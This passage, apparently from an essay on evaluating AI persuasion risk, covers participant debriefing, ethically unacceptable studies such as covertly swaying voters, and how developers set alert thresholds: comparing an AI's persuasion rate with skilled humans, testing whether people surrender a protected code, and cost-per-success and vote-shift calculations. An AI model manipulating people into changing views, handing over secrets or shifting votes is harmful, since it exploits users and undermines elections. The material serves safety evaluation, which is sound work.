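Participants also need a proper debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written text and a mandatory quiz, and an ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Debriefing can correct a false claim, but it may not return participants' opinions to what they were before the study, so researchers should measure those opinions again afterwards.

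If a developer suspects that its assistant already leans to one side, it can avoid most of the objection by giving a random half of consenting users a version with the lean removed and comparing the two groups. Nobody in the study would receive more persuasion than they were already getting. Some studies should not happen at all. For example, secretly pushing thousands of voters towards a candidate just before an election could change the result, and explaining the study to them afterwards would not undo that.

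### Setting alert thresholds

An alert threshold is a test result that commits a developer to adding safeguards or testing further. Its unit has to match the threat.

For a chosen target, the developer should measure the share of people who move past a set point in an assigned conversation, and compare it with the share that skilled humans achieve in the same channel. In the 2026 experiments, the AI moved 48% of opponents to support, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. An alert set at the best human group's rate would already have gone off. But changing sides in a survey is weak evidence that someone would approve a fraudulent payment. A better test would ask participants to protect something, such as a code worth part of their bonus, and count how many give it away. Because false reassurance is the worse mistake, the developer should compare the top of the model's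 confidence interval with the human rate.

For the wide net, the threshold should be set in successes per dollar. Suppose a developer wants an alert if an attacker could get one success for $100 of computing. At 5 cents per conversation, $100 pays for 2,000 conversations, so the threshold is a success rate of 0.05%. Evaluators would need about 6,000 conversations without a success to show that a model is below this threshold, since no successes in *n* attempts still leaves an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the success rate. At $5 per participant, that costs $30,000, which a large developer can easily afford. A threshold of one success per $1,000 would be ten times as strict and cost $300,000 to test.

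For small shifts, the developer first has to decide what average change across all its users would matter. If it sets the limit at half a percentage point in vote choice, confirming that an unbiased assistant stays below the limit takes about 157,000 people per group, or about 30,000 if earlier answers predict later ones very well. A developer could hardly run a study this large before release, so it has to base the first threshold on a calculation. Suppose a conversation changes vote choice by at most 3 percentage points, and 5% of users discuss an election with the assistant. The average change is then at most 0.15 points, which is under the limit. If the share who discuss it later rises to 20%, the figure becomes 0.6 points and the alert goes off, even though the model hasn't changed.
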